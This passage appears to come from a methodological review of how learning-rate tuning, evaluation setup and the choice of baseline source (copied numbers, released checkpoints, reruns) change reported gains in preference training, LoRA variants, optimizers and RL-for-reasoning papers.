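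Differences in how the two studies trained DPO may explain their different results. Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during DPO training and ran a separate hyperparameter search for DPO, which led them to a learning rate of 1e-7 on all three tasks. Xu and colleagues used a rate ten times higher. Their iterative DPO, which is closer to the online version, performed much closer to PPO than ordinary DPO did. The studies also used different models. A 2B reward model may be too inaccurate for PPO to learn much from, and Spangher and colleagues note that training with a reward model gets harder when both models are small.

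One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. It would use one model and the HH-RLHF data to compare PPO with the three changes, PPO without them, online DPO, and offline DPO, each at learning rates from well below 1e-7 up to 1e-5. Until somebody runs it, the claim that PPO beats DPO is better supported for programming than for dialogue.

### PPO against GRPO

GRPO has replaced PPO in much recent work on reasoning models, and the table from Spangher and colleagues seems to support this choice. GRPO beats PPO by 17 points on TL;DR and by 9 on H/H, with the same number of values in each grid. The TL;DR gap is well outside the noise from 200 prompts, but the H/H gap is borderline.

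The comparison has a built-in imbalance, though. GRPO usually computes the advantage of answer $i$ in a group as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the group's average reward and $s$ a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. This is a form of advantage normalization, which did more for PPO on APPS than anything else that Xu and colleagues tried. If PPO ran without it, part of GRPO's lead comes from a feature that PPO can have as well.

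The hyperparameter specific to GRPO was the group size, the number of answers sampled per prompt, with values of 10, 20 and 50. If both methods saw the same number of prompts and PPO sampled one answer for each, GRPO learned from at least ten times as many answers. GRPO would then have used much more computation even if both methods were given the same number of configurations. A fair test would give PPO normalized advantages and the same number of answers per update, and it could favour either method.

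### A gain that tuning the learning rate is unlikely to remove

Some reported gains are so large, and have such a clear cause, that tuning the baseline better probably wouldn't erase them. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, report such a gain on reasoning puzzles. Their method trains with GRPO but keeps generating new problems at the edge of what the model can solve. On the DICE task, it reached 71.8 after long training, against 33.3 for the baselines, which had stopped improving.

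A GRPO baseline with a fixed set of problems stops improving because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If all answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. Multiplying zero by a higher learning rate still gives zero, so once a model has mastered the solvable problems in its training set, no learning rate will make it learn more from them.

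Faro and colleagues therefore measure how useful a problem is by

$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[s\ge 1]-\frac{s}{n},$$

where $s$ is the number of correct answers out of $n$, and the first term is 1 if at least one answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With eight answers, a problem solved twice gets 0.75, while one solved eight times or never gets 0. Their method draws more problems from the difficulty levels with high values, and sometimes alters a level slightly or tries a random one.

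A learning-rate sweep is still worthwhile because a bad rate could make a baseline stop improving early. But the choice of training problems may matter more. The test covers all difficulty levels, and a baseline trained on a fixed set of problems that are too easy or too hard would do badly at any learning rate. The new method also has several settings that GRPO alone lacks, including how often it explores, how often it alters a level and how quickly it returns to old ones. A fair comparison would tune the baselines' mix of problems to a similar extent.

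### Where the searches agree and conflict

Gorbatovski et al. and Spangher et al. both found that DPO remains hard to beat once its own hyperparameters are tuned. Only GRPO had a noticeable lead over it, on one of two tasks, and the other losses that scored higher did so by margins within the noise. These results support using DPO as a default more strongly than the oxRL study does, because Li didn't tune the losses.

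Model size could explain why the two studies' results on pointwise losses, which learn from single answers, seem to conflict. In the experiments of Spangher and colleagues, the pointwise losses KTO and DRO scored 59% and 58% on H/H, above the pairwise losses IPO and SLiC. But those models had only 2 billion parameters, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found almost no gap between pointwise and pairwise losses at 3 billion. Because the judge was noisy, the data would also fit other explanations.

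The IPO results are harder to reconcile. Both studies tuned IPO, but it was among the best losses in one and no better than SFT on H/H in the other. Its target for the gap between the two log ratios is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 500 at the beta of 0.001 that worked best for general chat. If the KL weight served as beta in the other study, the targets there lay between about 1.7 and 10, so the two searches didn't overlap.

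In both studies, the best learning rates may also lie below the range searched. On Mistral 7B, six of eight losses did best at the lowest rate tried, 3e-7. On Gemma, about two thirds of the winning configurations used the lowest rate, 1e-7. Extending both searches to lower rates would take only a few more runs per method and could still change the rankings.

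## Retuned baselines in fine-tuning, optimizers and other machine learning

The groups that retuned alignment methods could run only small grids. Researchers in other parts of machine learning have also retuned baselines, using more runs or runs that needed less compute. In most cases the reported gains shrank, and the learning rate alone was often enough to explain why.

### LoRA and nine of its variants

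Many teams that align models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). They keep each pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. A layer with input $x$ then computes

$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

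Researchers have proposed dozens of variants, often reporting large gains. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked how 64 papers on such variants handled tuning. Forty-six reported results from a fixed learning rate, and only one of the 64 considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

Lee and colleagues then compared plain LoRA with nine variants. Five, including PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, start the matrices $A$ and $B$ at different values than plain LoRA does. DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA change how the layer uses the two matrices, and LoFT changes the optimizer's updates. The researchers tried four learning rates per factor of ten, over a range wide enough to include each method's best rate. For some models and tasks, they also varied the batch size and rank.

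Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, for maths, and the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another. GraLoRA came first, 0.02 points ahead of LoRA-GA. On three larger models, they tested only four of the variants, and the gap between the best and worst methods ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points.

The results for Gemma-3-1B show how a fixed learning rate can create a winner. These are accuracies on maths problems at a batch size of 64 and a rank of 128, averaged over three runs:

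| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | DoRA (%) | MiLoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| 6.3e-5 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 18.1 |
| 2e-4 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| 3.6e-4 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 6.3e-4 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
| 1.1e-3 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 15.5 |

In a comparison run only at a learning rate of 2e-5, PiSSA's accuracy would be 50% higher than LoRA's. In one run only at 1.1e-3, it would be 4.3 points lower. The two methods' best scores differ by 0.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.8.

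Tuning the batch size would not have made up for a bad learning rate. PiSSA scored at most 16.1% across three batch sizes when the learning rate was fixed at 2e-5, but reached about 20.6% at each of those batch sizes when the learning rate was tuned.

The variants may still have small advantages. When Lee and colleagues tuned both learning rate and batch size on this task, plain LoRA had the lowest peak score of the five methods, but by at most half a point. The order of the methods also changed with the rank. PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.7 points at ranks of 32 or less and led by 0.3 at a rank of 256, while MiLoRA tended to do better at low ranks. Testing at only one rank could therefore make either variant look like an improvement.

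The results also do not cover every variant. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, whose paper reported a gain of about 2% over LoRA after its own thorough learning-rate search.

### Why the best learning rates differ

The reason lies in how sharply the loss curves. Suppose that the loss along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, a bowl with its lowest point at zero and curvature $\lambda$. Its slope is $\lambda\theta$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ takes the weight from $\theta$ to

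$$\theta-\eta\lambda\theta=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta.$$

If $\eta=1/\lambda$, the weight reaches the bottom in one step. If $\eta$ is above $2/\lambda$, each step overshoots and ends further from the bottom than it began, so training diverges. A bowl with ten times the curvature therefore needs about a tenth of the learning rate.

The loss of a real model curves by different amounts in different directions. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Lee and colleagues estimated this eigenvalue for each layer of Qwen3-0.6B at the start of training. In one type of attention matrix, the curvature with PiSSA was about ten times that with plain LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was ten times lower. With MiLoRA, the curvature was about twice as high and the best rate about three times lower. For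 OLoRA and LoRA-GA, the curvature was up to 100 times as high but the best rate only 18 times lower, so the rule predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

The starting values of LoRA's two matrices affect curvature because each matrix multiplies any change in the other. Plain LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, so changing $A$ has no effect at first. PiSSA fills both matrices with the largest components of the pretrained weights, so the same learning rate changes the layer's output much more. Variants like PiSSA therefore have partly the same effect as a higher learning rate in plain LoRA.

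He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, found an extreme case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 maths examples with LoRA and its variants at eight learning rates. At 1e-6, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% on GSM8K and plain LoRA 52.82%. At 1e-4, plain LoRA reached 75.51%, and the best variant, LoRA+, had 75.59%. The remaining gap is a single test problem. (He and colleagues used one seed, so the order of such close scores means nothing.)

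LoRA-GA's first gradients are about 100 times as large as plain LoRA's, which helps when the learning rate is too low for plain LoRA to learn much. Its 11-point lead at a learning rate of 1e-6 may well be reproducible, but that rate is too low for training a good maths model with LoRA.

Using the same settings for every method can also hurt the newer method. When He and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training, the scores of most variants hardly changed, but LoRA-GA's fell from 72.02% to 51.33%. LoRA-GA's starting values don't account for dropout, so a comparison that used dropout for every method would have made it look ineffective.

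Retuning the baselines can shrink a reported gain without eliminating it. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Kialy and Ben-Artzi, 2026) proposes training only selected parts of a vision model, which is meant to take fewer epochs. After 10 epochs, the method led the best baseline by 4.0 points, but the baselines used schedules written for 100 epochs. When the researchers gave each baseline a schedule for 10 epochs and a choice of five learning rates, the lead was 0.7 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first averages 19 tasks and the second only six of them. Still, unsuitable schedules probably explain much of the original lead.

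### Optimizers that promised to halve training

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at every step (weight decay). Researchers who propose a new optimizer usually report a speed-up, which is how many times as much data or compute AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They started near each optimizer's published settings and tried every listed value of one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed. They kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through the hyperparameters this way until they found no further improvement.

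In one example, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. This looks trivial, but in pretraining a small difference in loss is worth a lot of compute. If the loss $L$ falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute, then for small changes

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C}\approx-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}.$$

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that estimates of $\alpha$ for language models go as low as 0.05. At that value, AdamW's 1% improvement in loss is equivalent to about 20% of the compute. Slightly undertuning the baseline can therefore make a competing optimizer look much faster.

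This seems to have happened often. Several papers that claimed a speed-up of 2 took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe makes AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Against their tuned AdamW, the alternatives did much less well than claimed:

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Up to 520M parameters | 1.2B parameters |
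|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| SOAP | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| MARS | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | none of significance | not tested |

The highest measured speed-up for any optimizer was 1.4 times. The speed-up claimed for SOAP came closest to its measured value, and the SOAP paper was one of the few that ran a separate hyperparameter search for the baseline.

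The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data. According to Wen and colleagues, AdamW's best learning rate is much lower on such data than on shuffled data. So even a careful search can produce a result that does not hold in a correct setup.

Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

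The remaining speed-ups are measured by loss, and at 1.2 billion parameters they did not lead to better benchmark scores. After the longest training runs, AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98%.

### A real gain that bad tuning can hide

Wen and colleagues concluded that the speed-ups shrink as models grow. But they could not repeat the full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters, so they predicted the best settings from smaller models and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the predictions were less accurate for Muon and SOAP than for AdamW, the advantage of Muon and SOAP would appear to shrink.

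Qiu and colleagues tested this possibility with Muon, SOAP and the older, related optimizer Shampoo. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The learning-rate rule is meant to keep each update's effect on a layer's output the same at any layer width. It differs between optimizers because they turn gradients into updates of different sizes. They found that dividing weight decay by the width worked well for all the optimizers.

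With these rules, all three optimizers kept a speed-up of about 1.4 over AdamW at every size. When Qiu and colleagues left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the speed-up soon disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's speed-up fell below 1.1 for the largest model. They also tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay on larger models, for both AdamW and the other optimizers, and found no better settings.

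It is hard to say which group is right about models above a billion parameters, because they also used different data, batch sizes and training lengths. But Qiu and colleagues show that methods tuned equally on a small model can be unequally tuned on a large one. The same could happen if researchers tune two preference losses on a 1B model and reuse the settings at 8B.

### Muon with equal data, time and tuning

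Muon also kept part of its advantage in a small benchmark, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026). They tested 23 configurations each of Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. They selected the best configurations using one seed and retrained them with five others. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs, by 5% to 7% on average for the language models and by 12% to 26% for the image models.

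That comparison gives both optimizers the same amount of data. But Muon's updates take much longer to compute, and in these runs it processed data at 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed. To compare the optimizers at equal training time, the researchers averaged the validation loss over the whole run. On this measure, Muon was still about 20% better on images, but AdamW was 3% to 7% better on language. A faster implementation of Muon or larger models could change that. For the time comparison, the researchers also reused the configurations they had picked for equal data, so they tuned neither optimizer for speed.

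Muon was also harder to tune. Akhtar and colleagues estimated how much worse a user's results would be after trying only a few of the 23 configurations at random. With one try, Muon's average loss over training was 13.7% worse than with its best configuration, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With five tries, the figures were 1.7% and 0.4%. On the language models, Muon's advantage with equal data was only 3% to 4% on this measure, so if these figures hold for those models, AdamW would be slightly ahead after one random try.

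AdamW also lost some comparisons in a benchmark of diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise step by step. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) gave seven optimizers the same hyperparameter search of 50 or 100 trials per task and retrained the winning configurations with three seeds. Other optimizers clearly beat AdamW on two of the four tasks. One task used news sentences, and Muon reached a perplexity of 61.6 against 68.2 for AdamW (lower is better). The other used small molecules, and the gains were at most 0.3%.

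### Two earlier cases

The problem is older than large language models. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Melis and colleagues (2017) of the LSTM, for years the standard network for modelling text. Melis and colleagues traced the apparent gains of two published designs over the LSTM to more careful tuning, and found that the standard LSTM did best when the comparison was tuned fairly.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion about GANs, which train one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Most of the GAN variants they tested reached similar scores with enough tuning and repeated runs.

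### A small search on The Well

Retuning changes results most when the baselines were never meant to be competitive. The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations used to train models that predict the next state of a system. Its creators published scores for four baselines, trained with little or no tuning and a limit of 12 hours per run. They presented these scores as examples, but later papers used them as benchmarks.

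Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, retuned the TFNO baseline. The TFNO is a compressed version of the Fourier neural operator (FNO), a network that processes a field, such as pressure, through its spatial frequencies. The researchers tried tens of configurations per dataset, kept the 12-hour limit and gave the model one past state as input, whereas the original baselines received up to four.

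The tuned TFNO had a lower error than both the published TFNO and the published FNO on 15 of 17 tasks. Its error was 22 times smaller than the published TFNO's on a simulation of sound waves in a maze, and 27 times smaller on one of flows on a rotating planet. Tuning hardly helped on several three-dimensional tasks.

The tuned TFNO is behind the best of the four published baselines on six tasks, so these results are not evidence that it is the best model for these data. Two of those baselines are convolutional networks, which Pincha and colleagues did not tune and which might improve as much with tuning. One of the researchers, Anima Anandkumar, helped to invent the FNO, so the group had a reason to want better scores for it. They trained each chosen configuration only once, although noise between seeds could hardly explain a factor of 22.

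The 12-hour limit also affected the choice of settings. When Pincha and colleagues repeated the search on the maze task with 36 hours per run, they chose a larger model and a lower learning rate, and the error fell by another factor of 4.7. The model then beat the best convolutional baseline on this task, though it trained for three times as long as the baseline. A short time limit favours configurations that learn quickly, even if others would do better with more time.

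### What carries over to alignment

The point about learning rates applies most directly to preference training. The best learning rate depends on the curvature of the loss and the size of the updates, and a new preference loss can change either. Teams that use LoRA for preference training have another reason to search again, since a good rate for training all the weights may be too low for LoRA. In the oxRL study, Li used LoRA for the 7B models and listed a learning rate of 1e-6 for every method. Plain LoRA learned too little at that rate in the supervised runs of He and colleagues. Preference losses often need lower rates than supervised training, so the 7B models weren't necessarily undertrained, but a few runs at higher rates would show whether they were.

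The sizes of these effects do not transfer to alignment training. The factor of 22 on The Well came from baselines with hardly any tuning, while many alignment papers search at least a few settings for DPO. Pretraining speed-ups are also large partly because a tiny change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute, and win rates cannot be converted to compute in this way.

Alignment researchers also work with noisier scores. Wen and colleagues could act on a change of 0.003 in a loss of about 3.3, or a tenth of a percent. AlpacaEval 2 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so an alignment researcher learns much less from the same number of trials.

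The meaning of a better score also differs. Lower prediction error on unseen simulations means the model has become a better predictor, whereas a higher win rate or reward-model score may reflect better answers or only answers that suit the scorer's biases, even when the search budgets are equal.

Which method ranks best can depend on the metric, even when the metrics are objective. On the molecule task, Bolatov and colleagues ranked the seven optimizers by perplexity and by how closely the generated molecules resembled real ones. The optimizer that came last on perplexity came first on resemblance. Similarly, if an alignment team picks configurations by reward-model score and then reports win rates, the configurations it picks may not be the ones with the highest win rates.

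## Published numbers, released checkpoints and retuned baselines

Many authors don't have enough compute to retune every baseline, so most results tables include at least some baseline scores obtained with less work. Authors can copy a score from the paper that introduced the baseline, download the model released with that paper and test it again, or train a new model with the published settings. Searching for settings that suit their own base model and data takes the most compute.

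| Source of the score | Same for both methods | May differ | Whom an error tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published number | The benchmark, sometimes only in name | Evaluation, base model, data, compute | Either method |
| Released checkpoint, tested again | Evaluation | Base model, data, compute, goal of the tuning | The model whose habits suit the evaluation |
| Published recipe, rerun | Evaluation, base model, data | How well the settings suit the new setup | The new method |
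| Retuned baseline | Evaluation, base model, data | Search ranges, budget, skill | The method with the better search, usually the new one |

### Copied numbers

Copying a baseline's published score takes no extra compute and keeps whatever tuning the original authors did. But two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if both groups ran it the same way, and often they didn't. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) collected the evaluation settings behind 21 released reasoning models. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the developers had used sampling temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and answer limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Some reported a single run, and others averaged 64 runs.

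Differences in evaluation setup can be larger than the gains that papers report. Across nine models and three maths benchmarks, changing only the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one 1.5B model on five computer clusters, its AIME score varied by up to 8 points, even though they averaged over several seeds.

These errors can favour either method. A tight limit on answer length in the older paper makes the baseline look worse, and a prompt that happens to suit the baseline makes it look better. But authors are more likely to double-check a copied score when it beats their own method, so the errors that remain probably favour the new method.

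Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a good reason not to copy published numbers, because they changed how the benchmark was scored. They took questions from SYCON-Bench, which measures how soon a model gives in to a user who keeps disagreeing. The original benchmark uses a judge model, but they made the tested model choose between two fixed answers so that a program could score it. They warn that none of their numbers is comparable to SYCON-Bench's.

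Copying a published number is sound when it describes the same released model on the same test and several groups agree on it. For example, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) point out, in the discussion under their essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, that two other papers give 64.8% and 63.6%. A new paper that copied any of these numbers would be off by about a point at most.

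Even a published score can be the wrong one to use. A reader of the essay cited 55.4% from the Qwen developers' paper, but that score is for the full MATH benchmark, not the 500-problem subset.

### A starting model scored 15 points too low

Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. The baseline in such papers is usually the model before training, which is a released checkpoint. Each paper's team had tested this checkpoint themselves, and in most of the seven papers its score was well below the one reported by its developers or by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In several, the trained model's score was lower than what the starting model gets when tested properly.

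One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves greatly on MATH-500 even when training rewards it at random. The paper's score for the untrained model was 49.4%, against the 64.3% of Hochlehnert and colleagues, according to Graphcore Research, which reviewed the paper. The table adds the reported gains to the low baseline and then compares the result with the higher one:

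| Reward used in training | Reported gain | Implied final score (%) | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |
| Majority vote of the model's answers | 26.5 | 75.9 | 11.6 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| One training example | 24.4 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |

Measured against the low baseline, random rewards produce 74% of the gain from correct rewards. Against the higher baseline they produce 47%, which is still surprising but too low to justify the abstract's phrase "nearly matching". The rewards rank in the same order with either baseline because the paper tested all the trained models the same way.

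But the last column mixes two evaluations, and a reader of the essay objected to this. The better evaluation might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, in which case the reported gains would stand. Chandak and colleagues replied that they would have liked to retest all the models but that, to their knowledge, the papers had released no checkpoints. They had not rerun anything themselves, so their criticism also depends on copied numbers.

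A uniform shift of 15 points would put the model trained on correct answers at about 93%, which other results make unlikely. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model scores 82.9% in the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and three models that other groups trained from it with reinforcement learning score 76.5% to 79.4%. These three gained 12 to 15 points over the base model, which fits the 13.9 in the table much better than the reported 28.8. Most of the 15-point difference is therefore probably specific to the untrained model.

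The prompt could explain a gap of this size. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team as the disputed paper, reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Telling the model to use Python raised it by 15.0. A higher score after training is weak evidence that training helped unless the gain is larger than what a different prompt gives the starting model. The same page links to released models, so others could now test the starting and trained models side by side.

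### When an evaluation suits only one of the models

Using the same code to evaluate both models does not guarantee a fair result either. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) generated answers from released base models and from models that other groups had trained from them with reinforcement learning, then scored the same answers twice. Evaluation code uses a program called an extractor to find the final answer in a model's text. Some public extractors accept only answers inside a LaTeX command that draws a box, while Lyu's also accepts answers stated in plain words.

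Let $g_{\text{rep}}$ be the trained model's gain according to a public extractor and $g_{\text{fix}}$ its gain according to Lyu's. The share of the reported gain that comes only from the format of the answers is

$$\frac{g_{\text{rep}}-g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}.$$

On 500 science questions, the measured gain from training Qwen2.5-7B was 30.6 points with a public answer extractor and 9.8 points with Lyu's, which is 68% smaller. Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside maths, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, a reduction of 82%. The base models had stated most of their answers in plain text, while the trained models had learned to put theirs in the box.

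Lyu wrote the second extractor, so it could have been biased. As a check, language models read a sample of the answers without being told which model had written each one, and this gave a share of 77%. The 82% covers only comparisons in which the public extractors showed a clear gain. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers it to 75%.

The share of a reported gain that comes from format varies, so readers cannot subtract 80% from every gain. On a pair of 32B models trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. On free-form maths problems, both base and trained models boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, so extractors that accept only boxed answers measured the gain almost correctly. Format may therefore not have lowered the baseline in *Spurious Rewards*, although Lyu always prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B to box its answers, and other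 prompts could give a different result.

For anyone who has stored a model's answers, this check is nearly free. It runs on an ordinary processor and needs no new training.

### The case for released checkpoints

A released checkpoint has a large advantage over a rerun because the people who knew the method best did the tuning, and nobody else can weaken it with a bad learning rate or a mistake in the training code. If the baseline scores poorly, its developers can dispute the evaluation but not the training. Testing a checkpoint also takes far less compute than training a new model.

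Hochlehnert and colleagues used checkpoints in this way. They tested dozens of released models on the same type of hardware with the same software, tuned the sampling settings for each model, and averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks. One family they tested was Open-RS, three models that its developers had trained with reinforcement learning from a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%:

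| Benchmark | Starting model | The three Open-RS models | Largest gain when retested | Gain as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.7 | 28.9, 31.3, 29.7 | 2.6 | 10–15% |
| AMC 2023 | 71.5 | 75.0, 73.0, 69.2 | 3.5 | 10–15% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.4 | 53.2, 53.7, 51.8 | 1.3 | 10–15% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that none of these gains is statistically significant. On AIME, the standard deviation between runs was 5 to 8 points, so even with ten runs per model, the largest gain of 2.6 points has a standard error of about 2.9. The same evaluation was able to detect a real gain in DeepScaleR, which started from the same 1.5B model and improved from 28.7 to 37.0 on AIME 2024 and from 22.3 to 30.3 on AIME 2025.

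The repeated evaluations measure only the randomness in generating answers. Each checkpoint comes from one training run, usually one its developers released because it did well. Training again with the same recipe might produce a worse model, so a checkpoint can also make an old method look better than it is.

This practice is sound when the claim is about particular models. Someone deciding which model to download needs the one that works best, however its developers made it. The practice is also sound for measuring what training added to a starting model, as with Open-RS.

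### The case against released checkpoints

The training method is only one of the things that can affect a comparison between two checkpoints. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning gives larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, for example, the supervised model OpenThinker scored 30.5, while two models trained with reinforcement learning scored 14.0 and 19.7. All three are 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family.

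OpenThinker started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, which already scored 12.3, while the two reinforcement learning models started from the base version, which scored 3.3. OpenThinker was also trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, while the reinforcement learning models had to generate their own. The results are useful to someone with access to a strong teacher model, but they don't show which training method would do better with the same starting model and the same information.

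Developers may also have tuned a checkpoint for another goal. The two L1 models scored 24.4 and 27.7 on AIME 2024, below the 28.7 of the model they started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that this was expected, because the developers trained L1 for shorter answers rather than higher accuracy. Comparing a new method with L1 on accuracy would therefore test L1 on a goal it was not trained for.

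Models can also be tuned to one specific benchmark. LIMR, another model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beat its starting model by 10 points on AIME 2024 but trailed it by 0.9 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such patterns as a sign of overfitting. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 10 points is three problems, and one model's results are weak evidence. But Oat-Zero's lead over the same starting model also fell, from 7.3 points on AIME 2024 to 0.1 on AIME 2025.

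This problem also arises among the SimPO models that Meng and colleagues released. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score was 9 points higher in their second round of experiments, which used better-labelled data, than in the first. A paper that used the older checkpoint as its baseline would therefore have a much lower score to beat than one that used the newer, yet both could accurately describe their baseline as SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

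The difference between the rounds is large enough to reverse the ranking, since DPO from the second round beats SimPO from the first by 3.5 points. A new loss trained on the better data could also beat first-round SimPO without being a better loss. To compare losses using these checkpoints, authors would have to train their own method on the same preference pairs from the same starting model. Even then, the result would still reflect any advantage or disadvantage SimPO got from its original hyperparameter search.

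### When a published recipe does not train

Rerunning a baseline's recipe removes the differences in data and starting model, but its settings may not suit the new data and model. The resulting errors nearly always favour the new method, because its authors chose its settings in the setup they use for the comparison.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, report a clear case. Their method changes DPO's treatment of the rejected answer. DPO pushes down every token in it, including correct steps that the preferred answer shares. GAW-PO gives each rejected token a weight $w_t$ between 0 and 1, so the loss on one pair becomes

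$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[h(y_w)-\sum_t w_t\,h_t(y_l)\Big]\Big),$$

where $h_t$ is the log ratio of a single token. If all the weights are 1, this is DPO. A token gets a low weight if making it more probable would change the model in a similar direction to making preferred answers more probable.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained all the methods from the same 7B OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs. For the baselines, they mostly took the loss settings from the original papers or official code. With SimPO, the model did not learn at the original learning rate of 1e-6, so they switched to 2e-6, as they did for most baselines.

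| Method | Learning rate | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 39.86 |
| KTO | 1e-6 | 40.29 |
| AAO | 2e-6 | 40.52 |
| SimPO | 2e-6 | 40.63 |
| IPO | 2e-6 | 40.66 |
| TI-DPO | 5e-6 | 40.91 |
| DPO | 2e-6 | 41.02 |
| TIS-DPO | 2e-6 | 41.34 |
| GAW-PO | 1e-5 | 41.99 |

SimPO's failure is striking because the same settings had given its best result in the second round of experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

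One possible cause, which Dutulescu and colleagues don't discuss, is rounding. They trained in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, so a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. An Adam update at a learning rate of 1e-6 is around a hundred times smaller. Unless the training code keeps a more precise copy of the weights, most such updates leave the weight unchanged. If this happened, it also affected every baseline trained at 2e-6, and it affected GAW-PO, trained at 1e-5, less.

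The authors noticed the problem with SimPO because the model did not learn at all. With a learning rate that was only somewhat too low, SimPO would have received a plausible score, and they would have had no reason to investigate. They give no reason for training their own method at 1e-5, five times the rate for DPO.

The lead of 0.97 points over DPO is therefore weak evidence for the new weights. Dutulescu and colleagues also compared the two methods at the same learning rate of 1e-5 with seven values of beta, and write that the methods behaved similarly at the higher values. The main results table uses a beta of 0.1, one of those higher values, so much of the lead there may come from the learning rate.

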